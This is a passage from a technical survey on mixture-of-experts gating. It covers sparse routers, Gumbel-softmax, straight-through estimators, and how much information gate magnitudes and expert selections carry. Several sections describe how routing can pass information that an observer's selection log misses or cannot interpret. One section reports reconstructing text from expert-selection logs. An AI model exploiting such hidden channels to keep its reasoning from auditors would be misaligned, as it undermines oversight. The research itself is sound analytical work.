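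Exact zeros are rare partly because the routers adapted their scores to the function. The scores of the three sparse routers spread less than half as widely as those of the softmax router. 1.5-entmax drops the second expert when the gap between the two experts' scores is at least 2. The softmax router's scores had a gap that large for 7.8% of tokens, but the router trained with 1.5-entmax dropped the second expert for only 0.05%. Sparsemax and 2-normmax have the same threshold, so the difference between their rates of 6.9% and 21.3% must come from the scores their routers learned. The rate also varied with depth. With 2-normmax, one expert had all the weight for 54% of tokens in the first mixture-of-experts layer but for only 7% in the last.

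A log of selected experts can also mislead an observer, because the top-2 step always selects two experts, even when the second has a weight of zero and contributes nothing. For the 2-normmax model, such a log would include an idle expert for about a fifth of tokens. Leaving out zero-weight experts makes the log more accurate. The recorded selection then also shows whether a token used one expert or two, which previously could be seen only in the gate magnitudes.

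The same paper ran the trained models with one expert per token instead of two. Renormalisation then fixes every weight at one, which closes the magnitude channel without retraining. The loss rose by about 0.10 nats (roughly 0.15 bits) per token with every function. Part of that increase comes from losing the second expert, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

### Encoding the answer in the choice

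Once every weight is one, selection is the only channel left in the gate, and it can carry a lot of information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed this with methods that explain a classification by identifying the parts of the input that matter. These methods train two networks together: a selector, which receives the whole input and selects a few features, and a predictor, which must classify the input from those features alone. If the predictor succeeds, the selected features look like a good explanation.

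In one experiment, a method called L2X chose one pixel from each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose. The predictor, trained alongside the selector, had learned what each position stood for. A choice among 784 positions can carry 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to identify one of ten digits.

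To test this, Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a separate evaluator that had trained on random selections, so it could not have learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, close to guessing. L2X uses graded selections during training, which may have helped, but a comparison method with strict yes-or-no selections did something similar. That method scored 92.8% with its own predictor and 56.9% with the evaluator, and it marked some 1s and 7s by selecting few or no pixels.

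Penalizing the number of selected features, a common way to keep explanations short, makes such codes more attractive. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor is to select at most one feature. They therefore train the predictor on random selections, so that it can't learn a code from the selector. This gave 93.8% with the predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator.

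Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, argue that the remedy helps but doesn't fix the underlying problem. They prove that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it reveals. They give an example of a selector that breaks this rule, using two features, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum.

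| Both features | What the selector reveals | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | The first is 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | The second is 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | The second is 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The predictor receives at most one feature, but it can always infer both because each of the four views occurs for only one input. Oosterhuis and colleagues also describe a selector that cannot leak, because it picks features in rounds and each round uses only the values revealed in earlier rounds.

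A router can't follow that rule, since it reads the token's whole representation before selecting experts. But the experts also read the whole representation, so a code would be less useful to them than to a predictor that sees only one pixel. The observer's log also records the selection, but not the exact weights. If the selection encodes something, the observer has the code but may not know what it means.

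### Reconstructing text from the choices

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, from February 2026, shows how much information such a log can contain. The experiment ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, and kept only the unordered list of experts for each token and layer. It trained networks to recover the text from these lists. A network given the selections for one token at a time recovered 63.1% of tokens. A transformer given the selections for 32 consecutive tokens recovered 91.2% on text held out from training. Some of that improvement probably arises because a network given a whole passage can also learn which tokens tend to occur together.

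The selections have plenty of room for this. The number of ways to choose 4 experts from 32 is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

so one layer's selection can carry at most log2 35,960, or about 15.1 bits. Over 24 layers the ceiling is about 363 bits per token. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 entries, and identifying one takes at most 17.6 bits, about a twentieth of the ceiling. Actual selections carry less than 363 bits because the model uses some combinations far more than others. The measured entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, and the true total is lower still, since the layers partly repeat one another.

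This result also limits how much the exact weights could add for someone who has the complete record of selections. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 91.2% over a vocabulary of that size leaves at most about 2 bits of uncertainty per token, so the weights in all 24 layers together can add no more than that about the token's identity. The limit doesn't apply to a layer inside the network, because the layer doesn't have that record. A weight could still be a convenient source of information for that layer, even if the full record contains the same information.

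The attack had favourable conditions because the passages were short, the network had access to all 24 layers, and its training data came from the same model. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* still recommends protecting logs of expert selections as carefully as the text itself. This complicates keeping such logs to make a model easier to audit.

### Paths through many layers

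The same selections can also make a model easier to understand. Because a single expert usually handles unrelated tokens, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) study the sequence of experts a token passes through in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*. They recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. Tokens with identical paths tended to have related meanings. For example, one path grouped "overseas" with two Chinese words for the same idea, and another grouped words for cholesterol and sugar across three languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon followed visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

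Ye and colleagues argue that the narrow bandwidth of each routing choice forces the model to specialise across layers. Choosing the top expert out of 32 conveys at most 5 bits, so each layer has to send many different tokens to the same expert. But successive routers respond to different aspects of the token, and nine choices in a row can convey up to 45 bits.

To find out what the routers respond to, Ye and colleagues split each token's representation into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't. They could do this because the router is linear and, as Lasy and colleagues note, a linear router can use only linearly accessible information. They then grouped tokens by each part separately and drew ten tokens from each group. Groups based on the part that affects routing contained 4.3 different tokens on average, while groups based on the other part contained 1.1,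 mostly repeating the same token. An automated check rated at least 95% of groups of either kind as interpretable, so the routing part stands out because it groups different words by function, not because its groups are easier to interpret.

This supports the idea that paths have readable meanings, but it doesn't show that hard selection caused them. To test that, researchers could train similar models with narrower and wider gates and compare their paths. The paths also depend slightly on magnitudes, because gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per layer and the top one is whichever has the largest weight. An unordered log of the selected experts doesn't record which one that is.

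Ye and colleagues found that token identity is nearly absent from the part of the representation that drives routing in the middle layers. This seems to conflict with the reconstruction experiment, in which the selections were enough to identify 91.2% of tokens. The results probably differ because the reconstruction used every layer, and Ye and colleagues found that token identity does influence routing in the earliest and last ones. Repeating the reconstruction with only the middle layers would test this.

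### What hard gating costs

Models that learn discrete routing often do worse than dense networks with the same number of parameters. Liu, Mohammed and Raffel (2025), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, suspect that poor gradient estimates are the cause. An experiment on tabular data in *Soft Gates for Sharp Experts in Tabular Representation Learning* (2026) fits that view. Its network has a separate expert for each feature and a gate that weights the experts for each example. With a hard gate, the network was less accurate than the dense baseline. The best accuracy came from a softmax gate with an entropy term in its training loss, which concentrated its weight on the equivalent of 2.9 of the 14 features.

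According to the paper, the hard gate failed because training left some experts dead. This explains why a soft gate worked better for training, but it doesn't show whether the trained network uses information in the exact weights. An observer could easily describe the softmax gate as choosing about three features, even though its weights can still vary.

*Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (Ye and Borde, 2026) compares soft and hard gates with the same four experts and training budget. The experts corrected a basic volatility forecast for 1,027 American stocks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual volatility was 0.5469 with the soft gate and 0.0021 to 0.0034 lower with the hard gates, a small but statistically clear difference. The hard gates still did better than an ordinary network of similar size, which scored 0.5421.

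Some of those hard gates followed fixed rules, such as assigning each stock to an expert by its industry. A fixed rule needs no gradient, so poor gradient estimates can't explain why these gates also performed worse than the soft gate. Either the rules divided the stocks badly or the forecasts benefited from graded mixing.

Most other comparisons change k, which changes several things at once. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) tested a forecasting model with five experts on ETTh1, a standard time series. The squared error was 1.268 with one expert, 0.727 with two, 0.679 with three and 0.550 with all five. Adding the second expert produced three-quarters of the total improvement. It also gives a renormalised gate back its magnitude channel and task gradient, but it doubles the number of experts at work, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

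The evidence from image classification is mixed. *When Does Sparse MoE Help in Vision?* (Sun, Harn and colleagues, 2026) changed only k, the number of experts used per image, in tests on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The model did better than its dense counterpart with several experts per image and worse with one, a swing of about 3.25 percentage points that appeared in all five training runs. The paper's formula renormalises the weights of the selected experts. If the ImageNet models followed it, the selected expert in the top-1 model always had a weight of exactly one, so the router received no gradient from the task loss.

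Yet the same formula worked well on smaller images. For the CIFAR datasets, Sun and colleagues began training with all eight experts and reduced k to one over the first five passes through the data, so the router had a task gradient only until k reached one. On CIFAR-100, these top-1 models beat dense ones by 3.0 points on average over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, they were 2.2 points worse than dense models when the experts did 5.5% of the computation and 4.8 points better when the experts did 83%, although the experts were also larger in the second case. A fully soft gate over the eight experts beat the dense model on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet or its smaller version, Tiny-ImageNet.

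Hard selection can also be an advantage. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* finds that running only a few experts filters out noise in the input, and that such models generalise better than dense ones with the same number of parameters. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives an example where a soft gate does worse. The input is a number between −1 and 1, and the correct gate uses one expert for inputs up to zero and another for inputs above it. A top-1 gate can reproduce this rule exactly, but a softmax gate always has some error, mostly near zero, because its weights have to change gradually where the correct ones jump.

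## Gumbel-softmax, temperature and added noise

A top-1 gate with a weight of exactly one closes the magnitude channel, but it leaves the router without a gradient from the task. A common workaround is to train with a smooth approximation of a discrete choice and harden the gate afterwards. The best-known approximation, Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the router's scores. This noise limits how much information a gate value can carry, but a network can make the noise negligible by comparison if its scores are large enough.

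### A random choice with a gradient

Suppose a router gives each expert i a probability p_i, and a layer has to pick one expert at random with those probabilities. The layer can draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1 for each expert, compute the Gumbel noise g_i = −log(−log u_i), and pick the expert with the largest log p_i + g_i. This picks expert i with probability exactly p_i, but the choice is an argmax, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

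In November 2016 two groups independently replaced the argmax with a softmax: Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. The result is

z = softmax((log p + g)/T)

For a softmax router, log p_i equals the score s_i minus a constant that all the experts share. The constant cancels, so the scores can replace log p in the formula.

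In the first two-expert example, A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1. If the random numbers are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, the noise is 0.37 and 1.50, and the noisy scores are 2.37 and 2.50. B wins this draw, although A wins 73% of draws overall. B's weight is 0.53 at a temperature of 1, 0.79 at 0.1 and 0.999998 at 0.01.

At any positive temperature, the entries of z are strictly between 0 and 1, so z is never one-hot. The temperature does not affect which expert has the largest entry, and Maddison and colleagues prove that rounding z gives an exact draw from p at every temperature. Changing the temperature therefore changes only the magnitudes and does not affect the selection channel.

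### What the noise hides

Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two gate values gives

T log(z_i / z_j) = (s_i − s_j) + (g_i − g_j)

A later layer that can recover the gate values can compute the left side, because T is a known constant. The left side equals the gap between the two scores plus the difference between two Gumbel variables. That difference follows the standard logistic distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation π/√3, or about 1.81. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Question Guided Modular Routing Networks for Visual Question Answering*, use the same fact to build on-or-off gates by adding logistic noise to a single score, dividing by the temperature and applying a sigmoid.

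In exact arithmetic, the noise limits the information in the gate values, and the temperature only rescales the noisy scores. If two gates use the same scores and noise but temperatures of 1 and 0.1, each gate's sample can be computed from the other's, so both have the same mutual information with any label. The magnitudes lose their information only when the temperature is exactly zero.

The noise is effective at hiding the signal when the gaps are small. In the French and Spanish example, the gaps were 1 and 3, and without noise the weight carried one bit about the language. With Gumbel noise, the whole gate carries about 0.2 bits. About 0.07 of those bits are in the selection, which an observer can see. The selection carried nothing about the language without noise, but now expert A is selected 73% of the time on French and 95% on Spanish.

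However, each gate gets its own noise, so a reader can reduce it by averaging. If 100 tokens from one document all carry the same signal, averaging over them lowers the noise's standard deviation from 1.81 to 0.18.

### Three gaps with the same winner

The formula doesn't limit the size of the scores, so a network can also overcome the noise by making its score gaps larger. For example, if a label has three equally likely values, the router could give them gaps of 10, 20 and 30.

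| Gap between the scores | Chance that the other expert wins | Winning weight at T = 5, before noise | Range for noise within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.88 | 0.837 to 0.914 |
| 20 | 1 in 500 million | 0.98 | 0.974 to 0.987 |
| 30 | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.998 | 0.9965 to 0.9983 |

An observer who logs only the winning expert will almost always record the same one. But a reader that converts the weight back into a gap and sets thresholds at 15 and 25 identifies the label 99.1% of the time. The magnitude channel carries at least 1.5 of the label's 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

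Maddison and colleagues warned in 2016 that a relaxed choice among n options can carry much more than the log2 n bits of a hard one if it can take precise intermediate values. In their experiments on predicting the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, units trained at high temperatures tended to take such values, and rounding them to hard choices made the network perform worse.

### Low temperatures and limited precision

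Temperature starts to matter once the computer rounds. At T = 0.5, gaps of 10, 20 and 30 give winning weights within 2 × 10^−9 of one, so 32-bit arithmetic stores all three as exactly one. The losing expert's weight is still a distinct tiny number in each case, but that expert's contribution usually disappears in the rounding when the layer adds the two experts' outputs. It survives only in coordinates where the winner's output is zero or extremely small.

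The network could keep the weights distinguishable at T = 0.5 by holding the gaps below about 8. The three gaps would then be at most about 4 apart, and the noise would make a reader misidentify the label about one time in six. At T = 0.1 the gaps would have to stay below about 1.7, which is less than the noise's standard deviation of 1.81. Large gaps give weights that all round to one, and the noise obscures the differences between small gaps. This constraint requires both noise and a low temperature. Without noise, a network could cancel the low temperature by shrinking its scores.

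Bounding the scores directly limits how much information the gate can carry. If every score lies between −2 and 2, the gap between two experts lies between −4 and 4. That range fits two values that a reader can tell apart 98% of the time, so the whole gate can't carry much more than one bit, some of which may still be in the weight. If the scores can range from −5 to 5, the gap can take three distinguishable values (−10, 0 and 10), so the weight can carry more information beyond the selection.

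Many designers lower the temperature gradually during training (annealing). The gates start out smooth, which helps learning, and become closer to discrete as the temperature falls. Jang and colleagues used the schedule T = max(0.5, e^(−rt)), where t is the training step and r is a small constant, so the temperature never fell below 0.5. Recent schedules go lower but also stay above zero. *PolyGLU* (2026), which routes neurons among activation functions, lowers the temperature linearly from 1.0 to 0.1. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), which selects image tokens for a question-answering model, uses a cosine schedule over the same range.

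Such schedules make graded mixtures rarer without eliminating them. When two experts have equal scores before the noise, both weights lie between 0.01 and 0.99 in 98% of samples at a temperature of 1, 82% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.1. PolyGLU's routing was close to deterministic by the end of training, but gate values very close to one can still differ from input to input.

Annealing may not be necessary. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and didn't find that changing it was important in their experiments. They proved that at temperatures up to 1/(n − 1), samples can't cluster around an intermediate value, whatever the scores are. For eight options that limit is about 0.14, but the temperature that worked best was 2/3, well outside the range the guarantee covers.

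### Removing the noise after training

Most systems add the noise only during training. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which converts human movement into discrete tokens for a language model, uses a plain argmax after training so that the same movement always gives the same tokens. Jang and colleagues likewise turned their samples into one-hot vectors for evaluation.

Closing the magnitude channel requires the argmax. If a designer removes the noise but keeps the softmax, T log(z_i / z_j) equals s_i − s_j exactly, so later layers receive the precise gap. In the French and Spanish example, the information carried by the gate would rise from about 0.2 bits back to one bit. The later layers learned from noisy gaps, but if they could make some use of those, they can probably make better use of clean ones. A designer who wants to keep the random choice can keep the noise and round each sample, which closes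 the channel equally well.

### A noisy message between two networks

Noise doesn't have to be Gumbel noise to push values towards zero and one. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of networks to solve puzzles by sending each other one-bit messages. During training the messages were real numbers, so that gradients could pass from the receiver back to the sender. A component called the discretise/regularise unit processed each message m in one of two ways:

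in training: sigmoid(m + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ)

in use: 1 if m is above zero, otherwise 0

When noise is added before the sigmoid, it distorts extreme messages less than moderate ones. With noise of plus or minus 2, a message of 0 arrives as anything from 0.12 to 0.88, while a message of 10 always arrives as more than 0.999. A sender therefore communicates most reliably with large positive or negative values, whose sigmoid outputs barely change when rounded.

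One test was a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch. The messages clustered around the middle of the range when there was no noise, since nothing pushed them outwards, but separated into two groups when noise was added. Foerster and colleagues estimate that when σ is above 2, a receiver can reliably distinguish only two values, so the channel carries about one bit.

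The noise needed also depended on how much the networks could gain by sending extra bits. In another game, two networks had to tell each other which handwritten digit they had seen, one bit per step. Identifying one of ten digits takes four bits. With σ = 0.5 and four messages, the networks scored at least as well after rounding as they had in training. With one message, they kept only about 70% of their training score. They had learned to pack extra information into the real-valued message, and rounding destroyed it. Enough noise prevented this packing even when it would have raised the training score.

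This suggests that a router needs more noise when later layers have no other source for the information. A language model may therefore need less noise, because its later layers can also read the residual stream, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Binary gates in a recurrent network

In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018), Li, He and colleagues applied Gumbel noise to gates inside an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory. Its input gates control how much new information enters the memory, its forget gates control how much old information stays, and its output gates control how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. In an ordinary LSTM trained for translation, most input and forget gates had values around 0.5, which doesn't fit the usual description of them as open or closed.

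They first tried dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.2 without adding noise. They explained that this is equivalent to starting with gate weights five times as large and enlarging the gradients. Training can then shrink the weights, so the gates need not end up near zero or one. Their method added logistic noise to the input and forget gates during training, at a temperature of 0.9.

| | Ordinary gates | Low temperature, no noise | Noise added |
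|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on English text (lower is better) | 52.8 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Translation score, German to English | 31.00 | 29.73 | 31.95 |
| Translation score, English to German | 21.89 | 21.64 | 22.43 |

The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations (higher is better). Performance improved slightly on all three tasks with noise and fell with a low temperature alone. In the translation model trained with noise, the forget gates clustered near zero and one, and the input gates near one.

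The network also became less sensitive to the gates' exact parameters. When Li and colleagues rounded those parameters coarsely and cut off the extremes, the German-to-English score fell by 9.03 points with ordinary gates and by 0.51 with the noise-trained ones. They rounded the parameters rather than the gate values, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform with gates of exactly zero or one. They also didn't measure what information the remaining variation near one carried.

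They left the output gates graded because those gates usually need fine detail, and performance dropped when they also pushed the output gates towards zero and one. Forcing gates to be binary can therefore hurt performance in one part of a network but not in another. Equal weights damaged Qwen3.6, which suggests that some routers also depend on graded values.

### Where soft and hard routing differ

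A theory from May 2026 describes how much a softmax gate's errors change when a hard gate replaces it. Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, starts from the margin Δ, the gap between the two highest scores for an input. With K experts, the combined weight of all the experts except the winner is at most

(K − 1) e^(−Δ/T)

For eight experts, a temperature of 0.1 and a margin of 1, this is about 0.0003. Soft and hard routing therefore differ substantially only for inputs whose margin is comparable to the temperature, which lie in a thin layer around the boundaries where two experts tie. If the share of inputs with a margin below t is at most Ct^α, for some constants C and α, then the soft and hard errors differ by at most a constant times T^α. When the boundaries are smooth and inputs aren't concentrated near them, α is 1, so halving the temperature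 halves this bound.

Rastegar checked this on synthetic data with two experts. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.02 reduced the share of inputs within two temperature units of the boundary from 31% to 3.2%. It also reduced the gap in squared error from 0.120 to 0.012.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The softmax has no added noise, and the hard gate picks one expert.
- The model predicts a single number, and its error is the average squared error over the whole population of inputs, not a finite sample.
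- The correct answers and the experts' outputs are bounded.
- The same C and α hold for every router the model could learn.

The last assumption rules out a router that shrinks its scores as the temperature falls. Such a router could keep most inputs near a boundary no matter how low the temperature went, just as training could undo the low temperature in the LSTM gates. Rastegar stresses that the difference depends on the share of inputs near the boundaries, not on the temperature alone.

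The theory also assumes that the model ends at the weighted sum. In a deep network, a later layer can amplify a tiny difference between two weights, as the neuron that multiplied by 100 did in the 0.90 and 0.97 example. A small difference between one layer's error with soft gates and its error with hard gates therefore doesn't show that its gate values carry little information.

### Noisy gradients and the switch to hard gates

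Low temperatures make training harder because the gradient varies widely from one sample to the next. For two experts, the derivative of a weight z with respect to its own score is z(1 − z)/T, where T is the temperature. At T = 1, it never exceeds 0.25. At T = 0.1, it reaches 2.5 when the noisy scores are equal but falls to 0.00045 when they differ by 1, so a few samples produce large gradients and most produce almost none. Jang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between samples that are close to one-hot and gradients with low variance.

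*GSQ* (2026), which uses Gumbel-softmax to choose low-precision values for a language model's parameters, shows that the gradient shrinks exponentially as the gap grows relative to the temperature. The paper therefore replaces AdamW with Lion, a training method less sensitive to gradient size. This change raised average accuracy from 61.84 to 65.54.

The plain formula also adds computation in a large mixture-of-experts model. Every expert has a positive weight at any positive temperature, so every expert has to run on every token during training.

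Switching from soft training to hard use can also reduce accuracy. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues measured this in *Mind the Gap* (2025), using networks in which each neuron learns one of 16 logical operations, such as AND or OR. During training, each neuron mixes all 16 using softmax weights, and afterwards it keeps only the operation with the largest weight. The switch can reduce accuracy by about 3%, with larger losses in deeper networks. In networks trained without noise to classify CIFAR-10 images, about half the neurons had not settled on an operation by the end of training.

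Adding Gumbel noise and using the hard choice in the forward pass, a straight-through method, reduced the loss from switching to hard choices by 98%. Noise alone also helped, but less. Yousefi and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation in which noise adds a penalty of π²/(12T²) times the curvature of the loss, where T is the temperature. Training then favours solutions where small changes in the scores don't matter, so rounding is less likely to hurt them. But the omitted terms grow even faster than the penalty as the temperature falls, so the approximation is least reliable at low temperatures, where it predicts the strongest penalty.

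With noise and hard choices in place, the temperature mainly affected the speed of training.

| Temperature | Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Training steps to come within 1% of the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.6% | 972,000 |
| 0.10 | 57.0% | 632,000 |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 440,000 |
| 1.00 | 57.5% | 918,000 |
| 2.00 | 48.0% | 1,342,000 |

Adding noise without a hard forward pass can greatly worsen results. *GeoMotionGPT* reports that this change alone raised the error in reconstructing movements from 0.36 to 0.99 and left 323 of the system's 512 tokens unused.

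For some tasks, the noise itself improves performance. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a system that infers a program in a learned code and runs it with a neural interpreter. On problems that required new combinations of familiar steps, the system succeeded 97% of the time. Success fell to 76% when Gumbel sampling was removed from the part that infers the program, and to 5% when it was removed from the interpreter. One explanation for the 76%, suggested in the paper, is that the network may be able to learn nearly discrete codes without noise. Gumbel-softmax also trains stably only with a careful temperature schedule, according to the paper.

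## Straight-through gating and what it costs

Gates trained with graded weights and switched to hard choices afterwards can lose accuracy at the switch. Straight-through gating avoids the switch by making hard choices from the first training step. A hard choice gives the router no gradient, so the training software substitutes the gradient of a softmax whose weights the layer never applied. The hard choices close the magnitude channel and the substitute gradient still trains the router, but it only roughly estimates the effect a different choice would have had.

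### One formula, two passes

Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, write the gate as

Y = stopgrad(Y_hard − P) + P

P contains the softmax weights, and Y_hard is a one-hot vector with a 1 for the expert that has the largest weight. In the forward pass, which computes the network's answer, stopgrad changes nothing and the two copies of P cancel. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the software treats everything inside stopgrad as a constant.

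The table follows the first input from the two-expert example, where A outputs 10 and B outputs 4.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 |
| P | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Y_hard | 1 | 0 |
| Y_hard − P | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |

The layer outputs exactly 10. On the second input, scores of 3 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.95 and 0.05, but Y is again 1 and 0, so the output is again 10. With a soft gate the outputs were 8.39 and 9.72, and a later layer could work out A's weight from them. The straight-through gate is one-hot in training and in use, so the magnitude channel stays closed and later layers never learn to rely on it.

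In the backward pass, the term inside stopgrad contributes nothing, so the derivative of Y equals the derivative of P. For A's weight that is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, so the computed slope of the output is 1.18, the same as with the soft gate. The software therefore calculates that a slightly higher score for A would raise the output, although the output would actually stay at 10.

### A gradient that can point the wrong way

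Suppose the correct output is 9 and the loss is the squared error. Expert A's output of 10 gives a loss of 1, and expert B's output of 4 gives a loss of 25, so the router should keep choosing A. But A's output is too high, and the slope of the loss at 10 is 2. The estimated gradient for A's score is 2 × 1.18, or about 2.36, so gradient descent lowers A's score.

If training repeated this one input, A's score would eventually fall below B's and the output would drop to 4. The estimate would then reverse and push A's score back up, and the router could keep alternating between the two experts because the hard gate can't mix their outputs. With a soft gate, the output of 8.39 is too low, so the gradient would raise A's score until A's weight reached 0.83 and the output was 9.

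The estimate is wrong because it assumes the slope of the loss stays constant as the output changes. At an output of 10 the slope is 2, so switching to B, which lowers the output by 6, is estimated to reduce the loss by 12. The switch actually increases the loss by 24.

Statisticians call an estimator biased if its average differs from the quantity it estimates. The true gradient of an argmax is zero almost everywhere, so any estimate that can train the router is biased. It is more useful to compare the straight-through estimate with the gradient for a gate that picks A at random with probability 0.73, because that gate's average loss changes smoothly with the score. The true gradient of that average is 0.197 × (1 − 25), or about −4.72, so gradient descent raises A's score. The straight-through estimate is 2.36 when the gate picks A and −11.80 when it picks B. These average to −1.45, which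 has the right sign but is less than a third of the correct size. The average would match the true gradient exactly if the loss were linear between the experts' outputs.

The backward pass also needs B's output, even though B's weight is zero, so the full formula requires every expert to run during training. *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel) avoids this by running only the selected expert and multiplying its output by 1 − stopgrad(p) + p, where p is that expert's softmax weight. The multiplier is exactly one in the forward pass. In the example, the slope becomes 0.197 × 10, or about 1.97, because the estimate now compares A's output with zero instead of with B's output.

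### Adding Gumbel noise

Straight-through Gumbel-softmax adds Gumbel noise to the scores, runs the expert with the highest noisy score at a weight of exactly one, and uses the gradient of the noisy softmax in the backward pass. In the earlier draw, the noisy scores were 2.37 for A and 2.50 for B, so the layer runs B and outputs 4. The estimated effect of A's score on the output is about 1.5 at temperature 1 and 9.9 at 0.1. The temperature affects only the backward pass, so lowering it during training doesn't change how much information the gate passes on.

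The noise makes the router try experts that it would otherwise pass over. In the example with a correct output of 9, occasionally choosing B gives the average estimate the right sign. However, the noise also makes the choices, and therefore the gradients, vary more from step to step. After training, Muqeeth and colleagues remove the noise and take the expert with the highest score, still with a weight of one.

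### Information left in the choice

Neither version limits the selection channel. In the French and Spanish example, the router chose A for both languages, so a straight-through gate initially carries no information about the language. If knowing the language reduces the loss, training can shift the router's boundary until French goes to B, and the choice then carries one bit. An observer's log would include that choice, but the observer might not know what it meant.

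Ahrac and colleagues found that experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models respond more strongly to tokens with higher router scores. The selected expert may do the same under straight-through gating, and a weight of one wouldn't remove that variation.

### Routing between frozen adapters

The study by Molavi and colleagues, from June 2026, is a favourable case for straight-through gating. Its experts are LoRA adapters, which fine-tune a language model by leaving its weight matrix W unchanged and adding the product of two small trained matrices, A and B:

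W + AB

Separate groups can train adapters on private data and share only the adapters. During training, each adapter's full update is added to the model. If a soft router later gives an adapter a weight of 0.73, its update is only 73% of its training size. Normalising a single weight to one would restore the size but remove the router's gradient, which is the dilemma of top-1 gating. The straight-through formula restores the size and keeps the gradient.

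Molavi and colleagues trained five adapters with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one each for school mathematics, science questions, medical exam questions, reading comprehension and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They then froze the adapters and had each one generate solutions to at most 1,000 prompts from its own subject. They used these solutions to train a router, which picks one adapter for each token, and a small extra adapter in the model's attention layers.

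The table gives average accuracy on the five subjects for two sizes of Llama 3, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Method | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Soft top-1 | 65.67 | 77.74 |
| One fixed merger of all five adapters | 67.75 | 75.76 |
| Normalised soft top-2 | 70.81 | 78.33 |
| Hard unit-scale routing | 72.07 | 79.80 |
| A classifier picks one adapter per prompt | 72.79 | 79.87 |
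| Each adapter alone on its own subject | 72.69 | 79.72 |

Hard routing comes within 0.6 points of using the correct adapter for every question on the 3B model, and matches it on the 8B model. It also beats normalised soft top-2 by 0.8 points on Gemma-3-4B and 1.4 points on Qwen-2.5-7B.

Much of soft top-1's deficit on the 3B model seems to come from the size of the update. Normalised top-2 also uses graded weights, but its weights sum to one. It recovers 5.1 of the 6.4 points by which soft top-1 trails hard routing on the 3B model, but only 0.6 of 2.1 points on the 8B model. Top-2 also runs a second adapter, so these gains don't come from normalisation alone.

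The paper describes normalised top-2 as nearly single-expert routing, because the larger of the two weights averaged 0.71 on the mathematics questions. But the other adapter still received 29% of the weight on average. The 0.71 average is also close to the 0.73 in the two-expert example, where the exact value clearly affected the output.

### What the adapter results leave open

The two soft baselines in the table differ from hard routing in more than their gates. Both continue to train the adapters, with a penalty for moving too far from the originals, so they update about 606 million parameters on the 3B model, compared with 73 million for hard routing. This gives them more freedom to adapt but can also damage adapters that already worked well. Hard routing's scores also depend on the extra attention adapter. Without it, hard routing scored 67.51 on the 3B model, below normalised top-2,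 and 78.65 on the 8B model.

A better-controlled test kept the adapters frozen and changed only the router's training. All three versions of the router give the chosen adapter a weight of one in use.

| Training method | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through, no noise | 72.07 | 79.80 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 71.82 | 78.71 |
| Soft top-1 in training, weight of one in use | 66.49 | 77.42 |

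Training with soft weights and removing them afterwards was clearly worse than straight-through gating. On the 3B model, its accuracy in mathematics was 53.68, compared with 73.62. Molavi and colleagues conclude that the weight should be one during training as well as in use. The 0.25-point difference between the two straight-through versions on the 3B model is too small to mean much without error bars. With 750 prompts per subject instead of 1,000, the gap grew to 2.47 points, which suggests that the noisy version needs more data.

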